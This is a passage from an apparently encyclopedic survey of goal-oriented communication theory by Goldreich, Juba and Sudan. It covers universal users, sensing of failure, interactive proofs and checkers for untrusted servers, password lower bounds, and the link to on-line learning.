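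More generally, if the world reports R′ to the user in every round and R′ is never ⊥, then every helpful server is guarded-helpful relative to any class. The same holds if the user can see the whole state of the world and compute R′ from it. For a hard calculation, the world usually provides no such report, but the user can build its sensing from an interactive proof or a program checker.

### The universality theorem

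The main theorem is that guarded helpfulness is enough for a universal user. Let G be a compact goal and C a class of servers. Suppose that a program can list user strategies U₁, U₂, U₃, ... and can supply a sensing function and a grace period Bᵢ for each Uᵢ, such that:

- Each of these sensing functions is weakly safe with every server in C.
- For every server in C, at least one strategy on the list has a sensing function that is strongly viable with that server.

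Then a single user strategy robustly achieves G with every server in C.

The universal user works through the list. In the simplest case, strong viability holds with probability 1, and the user proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with U₁.
2. While it follows Uᵢ, it ignores reports of failure for the first Bᵢ rounds.
3. If the sensing function of Uᵢ reports failure at any later time, the user moves on to Uᵢ₊₁.

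The user never drops a strategy whose sensing is strongly viable with the actual server. Earlier strategies may have left the printer full of half-finished jobs, but strong viability holds from every starting state, so the sensing reports no failure after the grace period.

The user also never keeps a failing strategy forever. If it kept a failing strategy Uⱼ from some round on, then by weak safety the sensing function of Uⱼ would report failure infinitely often. Some of those reports would come after the grace period, and the user would then move on to another strategy.

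The user therefore drops each unsuitable strategy after finitely many rounds and either reaches the viable one or settles on an earlier one that also works. The total number of failures is finite, which a compact goal allows.

If strong viability holds only with probability 2/3, the user may drop a good strategy by chance, so it keeps returning to earlier strategies, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each time the user returns to a good strategy, it keeps that strategy forever with probability at least 2/3, whatever happened before. The probability of dropping a good strategy ten times in a row is at most (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000, and the probability of dropping it every time is zero.

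The theorem requires strong viability but only weak safety. The user has to know how long to wait before acting on a report of failure, so the grace period needs a definite limit. The user doesn't have to know how late a real failure will show up, as long as it eventually does. A longer delay spoils more pages, however. If the reports in the printer example arrived a thousand rounds later, the user would send a thousand more bits in the wrong form before changing its strategy.

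When strong viability holds with probability 1, the universal user also needs little more computing power than the strategies on its list. With any given server, it imitates only the strategies up to the one it keeps, so the most demanding of these determines how much computing power it needs. That amount may differ from server to server. By contrast, a program that can imitate every polynomial-time program normally can't run in polynomial time itself, because no single polynomial is large enough for all of them.

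For some goals, the user needs no feedback. Suppose a session succeeds if the right bit appears on paper at some point, whatever else the printer prints. The user can then send both 0 and 1 each time, and either printer will print the right bit once. For larger classes of servers, Goldreich and colleagues describe a user that tries the first i strategies one after another in session i. If the server needs strategy 12 and that strategy works at once, every session from the twelfth on succeeds. A universal user can therefore exist without informative sensing, but only when the extra output does no harm.

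### A server weaker than its user

The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on whether the user or the server has more computing power, so even a weak server, such as a printer that only copies or flips single bits, can be helpful.

Goldreich and colleagues distinguish goals by what the referee's verdict depends on:

| Kind of goal | The verdict depends on | Example | Could a user with unlimited computing power manage alone? |
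|---|---|---|---|
| Control-oriented | What the server does | Printing a letter | No, because only the server can act |
| Intellectual | The messages between the user and the world | Answering a hard mathematical question | Yes |
| Information-gathering | Facts that the server can observe and the user can't | Deciding whether to take an umbrella | No, because the user lacks the facts |

Juba and Sudan's original goal was intellectual, so their server had to be more powerful than the user to be of any use. Even a powerful server can help only if the user has time to consult it. In another example, the world sends the user a question in each round and expects the answer two rounds later. No server can help, because the question has to travel to the server and the answer has to travel back. With one more round, a powerful server becomes useful.

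The server may also have a goal of its own, such as a print shop that wants payment. Goldreich and colleagues extend the model to two parties that each have a goal, and the theorem applies to each separately. If both use universal strategies, both achieve their goals, provided that each strategy also helps the other party. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the strategies will help. For example, a customer who works through every way of getting pages from the shop may never reach one that involves paying.

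### The objection that this is only trial and error

Trying one strategy after another until something works is not a new idea, and Goldreich and colleagues expect readers to be disappointed by it. They reply that the theorem's contribution is the concept of sensing, and that going through a list of strategies is only one way to use it. Once a user can sense failure, a designer can replace the list with a better search where one exists. They prove that no method can do much better than the list for some natural classes of servers, and they conjecture that much faster methods exist for others. They don't recommend building the universal user as described.

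The designer also chooses the order of the list. A designer who is fairly sure of the server's format can put the matching strategy first. The user then loses nothing if the guess is right, and can still try the rest of the list if it is wrong.

In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan defends the method with the example of a tourist who asks for directions in an unknown language. A helpful resident will use few words and repeat them, as in "straight, straight, straight, then right". If the tourist knows that each word means straight, left, right or back, the two different words have only 4 × 3 = 12 possible interpretations, and the tourist can try them all. This works only if the tourist can recognize the destination, because wrong interpretations also lead somewhere and the tourist must be able to tell that it is the wrong place.

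The reply is partly fair, because the theorem separates two easily confused problems, noticing failure and finding a better strategy. But the theorem takes the sensing function as given, and Juba himself writes that nobody should be particularly happy with the performance of a user that works through a list. For designers of real systems, the most useful consequence is probably that a device should give its users some way to tell whether it is doing what they want.

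### Language games and universal agents

Goldreich and colleagues trace the idea that a message's meaning lies in what it achieves to the philosopher John Dewey and the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski in the 1920s, and from there to Ludwig Wittgenstein's "language games". In one of these games, a builder calls out "brick!" or "slab!" and an assistant brings the object. The builder corresponds to the user, the assistant to the server, and the referee checks what arrives. Wittgenstein worked mainly through examples, but a general definition makes it possible to prove when a newcomer could play the builder's part without knowing the assistant's language.

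The closest work in artificial intelligence is Marcus Hutter's universal agent, a theoretical agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment. Hutter's theory and the theory of goal-oriented communication address different problems, though some readers thought they were the same because both go through lists of possibilities. Hutter's agent acts on its environment directly, without a server that might misunderstand it, and receives the value of its actions from the environment. The user in goal-oriented communication may get no such feedback and then has to work out from its own observations whether it is succeeding.

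## When the user's own checks replace trust in the server

A user who delegates a hard calculation usually gets no outside feedback on whether the answer is right, so the evidence must come from the server. Juba explains how interactive proofs provide this evidence within the general theory. The proof's soundness makes the user's sensing safe, and the sensing is viable if the user can extract the proof from the server.

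| Goal-oriented communication | Interactive proof |
|---|---|
| The user | The verifier |
| The server, with the user's interpreter in between | The prover |
| Sensing reports success | The verifier accepts |
| Safety: a failing goal leads to a report of failure | Soundness: no prover gets a false claim accepted, except with small probability |
| Viability: with a suitable server, sensing reports success | Completeness: an honest prover gets a true claim accepted |

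### Where the match ends

Completeness requires only that some prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier, but viability concerns the server that the user actually has. A server that can only name the winner of a given Hex position can't run the sum-check protocol on request, so the user has to assemble the prover's messages from the server's answers. A proof is therefore useful for sensing only if the honest prover needs no ability beyond the server's.

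Soundness is also broader than safety, because a sound proof protects the verifier from every prover, while safety is required only with the servers that the user might meet. If the user relies on an argument instead of a proof, its sensing is safe only with servers of limited computing power.

A verifier gives one verdict on one claim, whereas sensing may continue forever, may report a failure late, and may concern a printed page instead of a claim. Rejection is also harder to interpret when the user and server don't share a language. According to the lecture slides *Semantic Communication* (2009), the user learns from a failed proof only that the interpreter or the guessed answer is wrong.

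### Checkers for servers without memory

Goldreich and colleagues turn any decision problem D₀ into a goal with infinitely many sessions. In each session, the world sends the user an input x. The user may consult the server for time polynomial in the length of x, then sends the world one bit. The session succeeds if the bit correctly indicates whether x belongs to D₀. The world gives the user no feedback on which sessions succeeded.

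The simplest servers in the examples answer every message z with one bit indicating whether z belongs to some problem D. The user knows only that D is equivalent to D₀, meaning that a polynomial-time user with a solver for either problem could solve the other.

Suppose D₀ is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to relabelling, and the server answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The user asks about two networks that differ, and the server answers 1. An interpreter that treats 1 as yes reads this as a claim that the networks match. The checker then looks for a relabelling and finds none that works, so sensing reports failure. An interpreter that treats 1 as no reads the reply correctly. The server then passes the shuffling test, and the user sends the world the correct answer.

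The method works for any problem that has a program checker. The user treats the interpreter and the server together as a program for D₀, runs the checker on that program with input x, and uses the checker's verdict as its sensing. With the right interpreter, the program is correct on every input, so the user doesn't need a long grace period. If the interpreter is wrong, the program may still give the right answer on x by luck, in which case the user answers correctly and can keep the interpreter until the checker finds a fault.

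This sensing is safe with every server without memory, because a checker's guarantee covers any program whose answers don't depend on earlier questions. The universality theorem then gives a single user who can solve D₀ with any server that solves an equivalent problem. D₀ can even be chess on an n×n board, which is EXP-complete, because EXP-complete problems have checkers.

### Proofs for servers that adapt

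Most servers do more than answer isolated questions with one bit. They may require a greeting, store earlier requests, or fail in a few sessions before they work properly. Goldreich and colleagues therefore also consider every server that enables some polynomial-time user to solve D₀ with a limited number of errors.

A checker may no longer be safe if the server has a memory, because the server can then adjust each answer to its previous ones. The user needs interactive proofs for both the claim that x belongs to D₀ and the claim that it doesn't. In both proofs, the honest prover must run in polynomial time with an oracle for D₀, because the user can expect a helpful server only to answer questions about D₀.

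The user acts as the verifier and also carries out the prover's calculations, asking the server through the current interpreter whenever they require an answer about D₀. Soundness doesn't depend on who works out the prover's messages, as long as the user keeps the verifier's secret coin tosses out of those calculations and out of its questions to the server. A false answer from the server then has the same effect as a false message from a dishonest prover.

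The network problem has suitable proofs because the user can search for a relabelling and run the shuffling test by asking only about other pairs of networks. Remembering earlier questions doesn't help the server cheat, since the user tests the relabelling directly and keeps the shuffles secret.

A helpful server may cause some failures even when the user has the right interpreter, and these may come late. For this case, Goldreich and colleagues relax viability so that it limits the total number of failure reports instead of requiring them to stop after a grace period. The universal user drops an interpreter only when the number of failures reported while using it exceeds this limit.

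Any problem with such a pair of proofs also has a program checker, but the converse is probably false. Chess on an n×n board has a checker, but because it is EXP-complete, it can have an interactive proof only if EXP is contained in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is false. A user can therefore check the chess answers of any memoryless server, but if those theorists are right, no user can do so with every helpful server.

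### Servers that the user can reset

A checker is enough again if the user can erase the server's memory. Goldreich and colleagues call a server resettable if a special message from the user returns it to its initial state. They assume that the user knows a single reset message that works on every server it might meet.

For each question from the checker, the user resets the server and starts a new conversation, as if the world had just sent that question. If the conversation produces an answer, the user gives it to the checker instead of the world. These conversations are indistinguishable to the server from real sessions. Because the server starts from the same state each time, its answer can depend on the question and its own coin tosses, but not on earlier questions.

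The server may still get some sessions wrong, perhaps including the first one after every reset. Suppose it makes b errors on average. After a reset, the user can ask the same question in, say, 6b sessions and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least 3b of the answers are wrong, which happens with probability at most 1/3, since otherwise the average would exceed b. For the ith question, the user repeats the whole procedure a number of times that grows with log i, which limits the probability of a wrong answer to 1/(i + 1)². Over an endless series of questions, these limits add up to about 0.64, so the expected number of wrong answers is less than one.

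| Servers the user may meet | Source of sensing | Works for chess on an n×n board? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless servers that solve an equivalent problem | Program checker | Yes |
| All servers that are helpful with a limited number of errors | Interactive proofs for both answers, with a prover that needs only an oracle for the problem | Only if EXP equals PSPACE |
| Helpful servers that obey a known reset message | Program checker | Yes |

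If each server has its own reset message, the method probably fails, because a user who sends the wrong message leaves the server's memory intact and the checker is no longer safe. The user must also be sure that the reset happens. Someone who restarts a device on their own desk has good reason to think it does, but a remote service can acknowledge the command and keep its records, so its user has to trust the reset instead of the answers.

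### Why friendly servers require the same protection as hostile ones

Goldreich and colleagues prove that if the class of helpful servers is rich enough, a user's strong sensing that is safe with all of them is safe with every server, including malicious ones. The probability of missing a failure at most doubles. So even a designer who expects only well-meaning servers in unfamiliar languages cannot settle for sensing that detects misunderstanding but not deceit.

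The proof builds a hybrid server, as Juba and Sudan did in 2008 to show that users who know only that their server is helpful can't solve problems beyond PSPACE. Suppose the sensing misses a failure with probability at most 1% when the user meets a helpful server, but some malicious server raises this to more than 2%. The contradiction follows in three steps:

1. Strong safety, in the version that the theorem uses, allows only a limited number of errors. If the errors exceed this limit and sensing has not reported failure in time, a finite part of the conversation is enough to prove it. Some number of rounds therefore captures most of the bad conversations, with a total probability still above 1.5%.
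2. In a finite number of rounds, the user's messages rarely exceed some length. One can therefore choose a length i such that, with probability above 1%, the conversation goes wrong and no message is longer than i bits.
3. The hybrid server treats messages of up to i bits as the malicious server would. It removes the first i + 1 bits from any longer message and treats the rest as a helpful server would.

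The hybrid server is helpful, because a user who adds i + 1 bits to the front of every message always gets help. But the original user doesn't add these bits, so with probability above 1% it has the same bad conversation as with the malicious server, and its sensing misses the failure. This contradicts the assumption that, with every helpful server, the probability of sensing missing a failure is at most 1%.

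The first step is why the theorem is about strong sensing. Under weak safety, sensing can report a failure at any later time, so no finite conversation can prove that it has missed one.

A server that turns malicious when messages are short is artificial, but programs that behave unpredictably on malformed input are common, and a universal user is likely to send a lot of such input before it finds the right interpreter. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the designer must know something about the servers beyond the fact that they are helpful, for example that all of them report their errors truthfully.

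Juba concludes that a user who must process information correctly with a sufficiently diverse population of servers needs cryptographic techniques, since its information has to be reliable even if a server behaves like an adversary. These techniques are relevant to a theory about misunderstanding because a user who can't yet interpret a server also can't tell whether it is friendly.

### When the user has to decide to stop

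A user can fail a finite number of times and still achieve any of these goals. A one-shot goal, such as deciding one input or sending one letter, allows only one attempt. The referee gives no verdict until the world reaches a final state, and then judges only that state. The user usually brings the world to its final state by sending it a last message.

Sensing for a one-shot goal must predict the referee's verdict before the last message takes effect, because after that the attempt is over and it is too late to report a failure. Goldreich and colleagues require that the probability that the attempt fails while sensing reports success be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the size of the job. They also require that, with a suitable server, sensing report success except with negligible probability.

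Every universal user for a one-shot goal already has such a test, because sensing can report success exactly when the user halts. A universal user working with any server in its class halts with the goal achieved, except with negligible probability, so the test is viable and safe with these servers. Juba states that one user can achieve a finite goal with every server in a set if and only if some sensing function is safe with the whole set and viable with each server in it.

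If the set contains all helpful servers, a simpler hybrid argument shows that a universal user will almost never halt with a wrong result, whatever server it is talking to. A malicious server can still keep the user waiting forever.

The theorem can also show that a design won't work. Juba applies it to the Internet Protocol, which carries packets of data but doesn't confirm that they arrive or that the recipient decodes them correctly. A device therefore can't adapt reliably to unknown packet formats using this protocol alone, and its designer has to get feedback from another source.

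### Which problems a user can delegate to any helpful server

For a one-shot decision problem D, the link between halting and sensing determines when universal delegation is possible. A proof system for D is competitive if its honest prover needs only polynomial time and an oracle for D. If both D and its complement have competitive proofs, the user can extract a proof of the right answer from any helpful server, as in the network example.

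Conversely, if D has a universal user, then both D and its complement have competitive proofs. The prover is a machine that only answers questions of the form "is z in D?". This machine is a helpful server, so the universal user gets the right answer with it in polynomial time. The universal user serves as the verifier. It accepts the claim "x is in D" if it halts with the answer yes, and rejects if it halts with no or takes much longer than it would with the honest prover. True claims pass because the honest prover is helpful, and false ones almost never pass because the universal user almost never halts with a wrong answer, whatever the server. The same argument works for the claim "x is not in D", with yes and no swapped.

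| Question | Competitive proof of a yes | Competitive proof of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the player to move win this Hex position? | Yes, as for every PSPACE-complete problem | Yes |
| Do these two networks match? | Yes, the user finds the relabelling point by point | Yes, by the shuffling test |
| Can a row of switches meet these conditions? | Yes, the user finds the setting switch by switch | Not from sum-check, whose prover has to count settings |
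| Can the player to move win this chess position on an n×n board? | Only if EXP equals PSPACE | Only if EXP equals PSPACE |

A problem whose yes answers have short certificates may still lack a competitive proof for those answers. Goldreich and colleagues cite work by Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser which makes it unlikely that every problem in NP has a competitive proof. Even if a server answers every yes-or-no question correctly, the user may have no fast way to find a certificate from those answers.

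A user short of memory rather than time, such as a handheld computer, can use a simpler kind of sensing. In his survey, Juba outlines a method for servers that solve a problem complete for P, such as evaluating a circuit. The user translates questions about each step of a long computation into questions the server can answer, which lets the user go through a record of the whole computation without storing it. The user secretly picks a random place in the record, remembers the few values there, and checks that the next step follows from them.

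If the result is wrong, at least one step in the record must be false, and the server can't tell which step the user is checking. If only one of 1,000 steps is false, a single reading catches it with probability 1/1,000, and the probability that 7,000 readings all miss it is below 1/1,000. The user goes through seven million steps in total but remembers only a few values at a time. The method therefore suits a user that can't hold the computation in its memory, rather than one that wants to save time.

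### What sensing leaves unprotected

If the user gets the referee's verdict from the world, or can see the world's whole state, it needs neither proofs nor checkers, but it has to trust what it sees. If a printer can interfere with the camera above its paper tray, the camera no longer provides independent evidence, and the designer should count it as part of the server. A user that relies on proofs also has to trust its own coin tosses and the checking program, but these are much smaller things to trust than a supercomputer, and the user controls them.

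Checks also come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Goldreich and colleagues point out that false guesses about a server cause only a bounded amount of damage, but their bound is on the number of failures, not on how much harm each one does. A wrong guess about a file format wastes paper, but a wrong guess about a command could wreck an industrial robot. The universality theorem doesn't cover this second case because it requires a strategy that succeeds from every state earlier attempts may have left behind, and no strategy succeeds once the robot is wrecked.

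If the world's reports arrive late, proofs from the server can limit the damage by revealing a failure much sooner. Practice sessions can also help. Goldreich and colleagues consider goals in which the user may start sessions that don't count, and resets the server before every session. Alongside the real jobs, the user practices on all possible jobs in order of size. If an interpreter fails on some small job, the user finds out during practice. The number of failures on real jobs therefore depends on how many small jobs the user has to try, not on the size of the real jobs. Practice takes up at most a fixed share of the user's time, but it must be harmless, and the server must not be able to tell it from real work.

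Sensing can't protect secrets. If two servers send the same messages to the user and the world, but one also keeps a copy of everything it receives, any sensing function gives the same output with both. A hospital that stores its records with a cloud company can check that the records are intact, but not that nobody has copied them. A universal user may increase the risk, because it sends its data in one format after another, possibly to servers that never help. In their follow-up paper, Juba and Sudan argue that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are verifiable and compatible. Keeping a secret from the server is not a verifiable goal in this sense, so the user has to encrypt the data or withhold it.

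Sensing also doesn't cover anything the referee doesn't check. If a goal allows extra output, a server that delivers the right message along with a thousand harmful ones still passes. The designer could write a stricter referee that rejects harmful messages, but the user would then need sensing that can detect them.

Over infinite runs, a user may not need to sense anything. If a user achieves its goal with every server in a class, a sensing function that always reports success is viable and weakly safe with that class, because there are no failed runs to detect. The user that sends the printer both 0 and 1 each time is an example. Strong sensing can't always report success if the goal requires a server's help and the class of helpful servers is rich enough. Always reporting success is unsafe with a server that never sends a message, so by the hybrid argument it is also unsafe with some helpful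 server.

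## The price of not knowing the server, 2009 to 2013

The universal user may fail at least once with every strategy that comes before the right one on its list. A strategy is a program, and 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits could describe one. If the right program is 43 bits long, trillions of others may come before it, and each additional bit roughly doubles their number.

Goldreich and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the expected number of failures. If sensing is strongly safe and strongly viable without exception, its delays are at most B for every strategy, and the first viable strategy is number i on the list, the limit is 2B + 4(i − 1)B. With B = 5 and i = 1,000, the limit is 19,990. For some classes of servers, no better search can avoid exponential growth.

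### Servers that wait for a password

Any helpful server S can be protected with a password x of ℓ bits. When a message begins with x, the protected version of S removes x and responds to the rest as S would. It sends nothing in response to any other message, and its state stays the same.

The protected server is still helpful. If some user achieves the goal with S, a user that puts x in front of every message achieves it with the protected version and fails the same number of times. The server checks every message, not just the first, so that such a user can succeed from any starting state.

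The argument also applies only to goals that require help. Goldreich and colleagues call a goal nontrivial if, for every user, the world can behave so that the provisional verdict R′ is never 1 while the server stays silent. They prove that for every user and every length ℓ, there is an ℓ-bit password for which the user cannot achieve the goal with fewer than 2^((ℓ − 3)/2) failures. For ℓ = 43, this is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

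The proof draws the password at random:

1. A message can begin with only one ℓ-bit string, so in m rounds the user tries at most m of the 2^ℓ passwords. A wrong attempt produces only silence, which gives no hint about where to look next. With probability at least 1 − m/2^ℓ, the user therefore gets through m rounds without any help.
2. Let m be 2^(ℓ − 1), half the number of passwords. With probability at least 1/2, the user then has no success in the first m rounds.
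3. If the referee gives a verdict in every round, this means 2^(ℓ − 1) failures with probability at least 1/2, and so at least 2^(ℓ − 2) on average.
4. If the average over all passwords is this high, at least one password must cause that many failures.

For ℓ = 43, step 3 gives about 2.2 trillion. The general bound is lower because R′ may stay undecided for long stretches. Goldreich and colleagues use a single number to limit both the number of failures and how long the referee may stay undecided. If the referee gives a verdict only once every thousand rounds, a million rounds without help contain a thousand failures. In general, m rounds without a success count as at least √m failures. With m = 2^(ℓ − 1) and a probability of 1/2, this gives the 2^((ℓ − 3)/2) in the theorem.

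No single password is hard for a user that knows it. The difficulty is that one user has to cope with all of them.

The password argument in the 2007 draft by Juba and Sudan assumes that BPP differs from PSPACE. Suppose a universal user for a PSPACE-complete problem needed much less than exponential time in the length of the password. If it ran with a simulated server that never answers, it would finish before trying every password of a suitable length. A helpful server with an untried password would also have stayed silent, so the user's answer must be reliable. An ordinary polynomial-time program could then solve the problem without a server, which contradicts the assumption. The later theorem doesn't need this assumption because the definition of a nontrivial goal already rules out success with a silent server.

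Passwords of this kind are common in practice. Juba compares them to the "magic strings" that identify many protocols. PostScript files, for example, begin with the characters "%!PS-Adobe". These ten characters take up 80 bits, so a computer with no information about PostScript would have about 10^24 strings to choose from.

### Compatible beliefs

In 2010 Juba and Sudan pointed out that a server may demand a password for different reasons. A designer who wants to keep strangers out intends the search for the password to be slow. The opening characters of a PostScript file also act as a password, but they aren't meant to keep anyone out, and the designer expects any sensible user to know them. The lower bound applies equally to both cases.

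One remedy would be to consider only servers that work with some short user program, but a program's length depends on the programming language, and the user and the server's designer may use different ones. Juba and Sudan therefore give each of them a belief, which is a probability distribution over user strategies. The designer's distribution Q describes the users the server is meant to serve. The user's distribution P describes the strategies the user thinks a typical server would accept.

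The agreement α(P, Q) measures how similar the two are. For each strategy one takes the smaller of its two probabilities, and then adds these up. Here is an example with four file formats:

| Format | User's probability | Designer's probability | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | α = 30% |

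The agreement is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no strategy in common.

Let t(n) be the average time that a user drawn from Q needs with the server, on the hardest inputs of up to n bits. Juba and Sudan prove that for a PSPACE-complete problem and any P from which one can draw samples efficiently, there is a universal user that needs time at most

q(n, 1/α) · t(r(n)),

where q and r are polynomials that depend only on the problem. The length of the right strategy no longer appears in the bound.

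This user draws strategies at random from P instead of following a list, and tests each one with an interactive proof, as before. In the example, where α is 0.3, at most 15% of the designer's users can take more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times the average, since otherwise the average would be higher. The remaining strategies make up at least 30% − 15% = 15% of the user's own distribution. The user therefore needs fewer than seven draws on average to find one, and each draw needs to run for at most 6.7 times the average. Not counting the time for the proofs, the total is about 44 times what a typical user of the server would need. The user doesn't know α or t in advance, so it has to try different time limits, which adds a logarithmic factor.

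Secret passwords add as much overhead as before. If the designer expects a single 43-bit password and the user considers all 43-bit passwords equally likely, the agreement α is 2^−43. But a user that gives the PostScript header a probability of one in a thousand has an agreement of at least 1/1,000 with a designer who expects only that header. A user that can't decide between two theories about which formats are natural can give half the probability to each, which at worst halves the agreement.

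The designer can help by making the server work with many kinds of users. A USB port can serve a printer or a memory stick because each device first identifies itself, and the computer then selects the matching software. Juba and Sudan construct a server that works similarly. Each user first describes the problem in which it will phrase its questions, and the server translates those questions into its own problem. This server can help exponentially many different users in polynomial time. However, the users must write their descriptions in a fixed language that the server knows, so user and server again need a small common language. Juba later conceded that nobody knew how to design servers for natural families of users and nontrivial goals.

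The user and the designers need some common expectation. In 2011, Juba and Vempala considered classes of servers without one in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*. Suppose that for every distribution over strategies, the class contains a server with which a randomly drawn strategy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making any progress within some time limit. A user that runs one strategy after another, each within that limit, then needs at least 333,333 attempts to have a 50% chance of success with every server. Drawing strategies from the distribution that best suits the whole class is roughly the best it can do.

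### Learning from mistakes

The method based on beliefs works for one-shot problems, but over an endless series of sessions it gives no finite limit on the number of failures. For such a series, Juba and Vempala used on-line learning, a model that Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced in 1972. The learner tries to learn an unknown function f from a known class. In each trial it receives an input x, predicts f(x), and finds out whether the prediction was right. It has mistake bound m if it makes at most m mistakes over any sequence of inputs, however long.

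Juba and Vempala prove that finding the right strategy is the same problem as on-line learning under these conditions:

- Each session lasts one round. The user receives a message and sends one in reply.
- The user's possible strategies are functions from the message received to the reply, with no memory of earlier sessions.
- Sensing reports on each session within one round. With at least one strategy in the class, it reports no failures after the first round. It may miss a failure only if that is the last one.

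A learner with mistake bound m then gives a universal user with at most m + 1 failures, where the extra failure is one that sensing may miss. Let f be a strategy with which sensing never reports a failure. If sensing reports a failure, the learner's reply must have differed from f's, so the learner has made a mistake it can learn from. Sensing may also accept a reply that differs from f's, because several replies may be good. This doesn't affect the bound if the learner changes its hypothesis only after mistakes, and any learner can be adapted to do so.

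Conversely, a universal user that fails at most m times is also a learner that makes at most m mistakes. For any function f, one can set up a goal in which the server only passes on messages and the referee checks whether the user's reply equals f(x), so every failure is a wrong prediction.

This equivalence allows designers to replace the list with any known learning method. Suppose the user receives a whole number in each session and must reply 1 if the number is at least some unknown threshold, and 0 otherwise. A user that works through the list tries the thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each mistake rules out only one of them. A better learner tracks the thresholds that are still possible and gives the reply that is correct for most of them, so each mistake rules out at least half of those remaining.

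| Possible thresholds | Most mistakes with the list | Most mistakes with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The number of mistakes now grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, so it grows only in proportion to the length of a strategy's description.

Juba and Vempala extend this to strategies that multiply each of n incoming numbers by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. Each mistake shows which side of a certain plane the true weights lie on, so the learner can cut away some of the possible weights. With known methods for choosing where to cut, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to n²(b + log n), where b measures the length of the weights in bits. For ten incoming numbers and weights between −511 and 511, there are about 10^33 strategies, but n²(b + log n) is about 1,100. The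 size of the incoming numbers doesn't affect the bound. This result confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that, for some natural class of servers, a learner could make far fewer mistakes than there are strategies.

The equivalence also shows where learning stops being useful. If the user's reply is 20 bits long, there are about a million possible replies, and a report of failure rules out only one of them. Juba and Vempala prove that if any reply could be the right one for any message, some server will make the user fail at least half as many times as there are possible replies. Even when replies are one bit long, most natural classes of strategies have no efficient learner under standard cryptographic assumptions.

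More informative feedback can remove the first of these obstacles. Suppose the message and the reply each have 20 bits, and each bit of the correct reply indicates whether a certain set of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones. If the user learns only whether it succeeded, it may fail about 524,000 times. If sensing also identifies one wrong bit in the reply, the user knows what that bit should have been and gains a new equation for the corresponding set. Twenty independent equations determine a set, and there are twenty sets, so the user makes at most 400 mistakes.

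### Practising on small jobs

Learning methods shorten the search. Goldreich and colleagues instead allow practice sessions with resettable servers, which make each wrong strategy less harmful because it can fail on small jobs that don't count.

After each real job, the user practises until practice makes up about half of all the rounds so far. Suppose the right strategy is number 100 on the list, and each of the 99 before it fails on some job of at most five bits. There are 62 such jobs. In the simplest case, where strategies carry nothing over from one session to the next and no real job occurs twice, the proof limits failures to 100 × 62 = 6,200 during practice and 12,400 in total, even if the real jobs are a million bits long.

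The method works best when wrong strategies fail early. If a wrong strategy fails only on 30-bit jobs, the user may have to practise on about two billion jobs before noticing. Practice also doesn't shorten the list of strategies. With a password-protected server, every wrong password fails on the first job, but the user still has to go through the passwords.

### Advice to designers and later reception

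By 2012, Sudan still could not name a universally efficient way to correct misunderstandings. In a survey the following year, Juba recommended that designers meanwhile decide early where the user's feedback will come from and keep the strategies the user may need as simple as possible.

Juba illustrates this with a network that changes its packet format, as the internet did in moving from version 4 to version 6 of the Internet Protocol. If most household objects are connected to a network, their owners can't be expected to update them all by hand, and updates sent over the network give attackers a way to break in. He outlines a device that would work out the new format without such updates.

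TCP, which usually runs on top of the Internet Protocol, confirms deliveries, so a modified version could report to the device whether a packet got through. To check that it has decoded an incoming packet correctly, the device needs a tag that the sender computes from the message using a randomly chosen function known to both ends. A wrong decoding will then almost never match the tag, if the new format is simple enough to encode in one pass with little memory. An optional security extension of the Internet Protocol already offers a similar feature.

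The device also only has to search for a short patch that converts the old format into the new one, rather than a complete networking program. There are 32,768 possible patches of 15 bits, however long the rest of the program is. Since a network sometimes loses correctly formatted packets too, Juba suggests choosing among the patches with a method designed for gambling on slot machines with unknown odds.

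Juba did not test this design. He wrote that it was too early to expect acceptable performance from the theory's algorithms, so it was probably too early for extensive experiments. He saw more promise in feedback that shows how far off a result is, and in planning methods from artificial intelligence.

The theory's originators and their collaborators wrote the main follow-up papers of these years. One, which Sudan summarizes, applies the idea of differing beliefs to data compression. Standard methods give more likely messages shorter codes, so a sender and receiver who disagree about the probabilities may end up with different codebooks. Juba, Adam Kalai, Sanjeev Khanna and Sudan found a method that works despite such disagreement if the two share some random bits. If their probability estimates for each message differ by at most a factor of 2^Δ, the average message takes at most H + 2Δ +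 C bits, where H is the entropy, roughly the best possible average when they agree, and C is a constant. A disagreement by a factor of two therefore adds at most two bits plus the constant.

It is unclear how widely engineers have used the theory since 2013. Its name makes this harder to trace, because in wireless engineering "goal-oriented communication" usually means saving capacity by sending only the information that matters for the receiver's task. For example, *Towards Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of measuring how much an update matters, such as the time since the newest update was generated. Goldreich and colleagues instead ask how a user can succeed with a server whose language it doesn't know.

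## Delegation since 2008: cryptographic shortcuts, quantum servers and machine-learning workloads

The GKR protocol saves the user little time on computations with many layers. The proof that interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE also shows that no interactive proof lets a fast user check computations that need more than modest memory. As Kalai points out, this rules out interactive proofs for computations whose memory grows in proportion to their running time.

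Arguments avoid this limit because they only have to be sound against servers with limited computing power. Ways to cheat may exist, as long as no real server could feasibly find them. This weaker guarantee lets the user check any long computation, whatever its depth or memory, possibly without a back-and-forth exchange with the server. But the user has to rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is too hard for the server to solve.

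### Committing to a long proof

In 1992 Joe Kilian gave the first such method for all kinds of computation. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a redundant record like the one that Babai and colleagues wanted a supercomputer to write. By then, researchers knew how to write these records so that a user who reads only three bits catches a false claim with a fixed probability, and repeating the check raises that probability. The record is longer than the computation, so the server can't send it, but the server must still fix every entry before the user asks for any.

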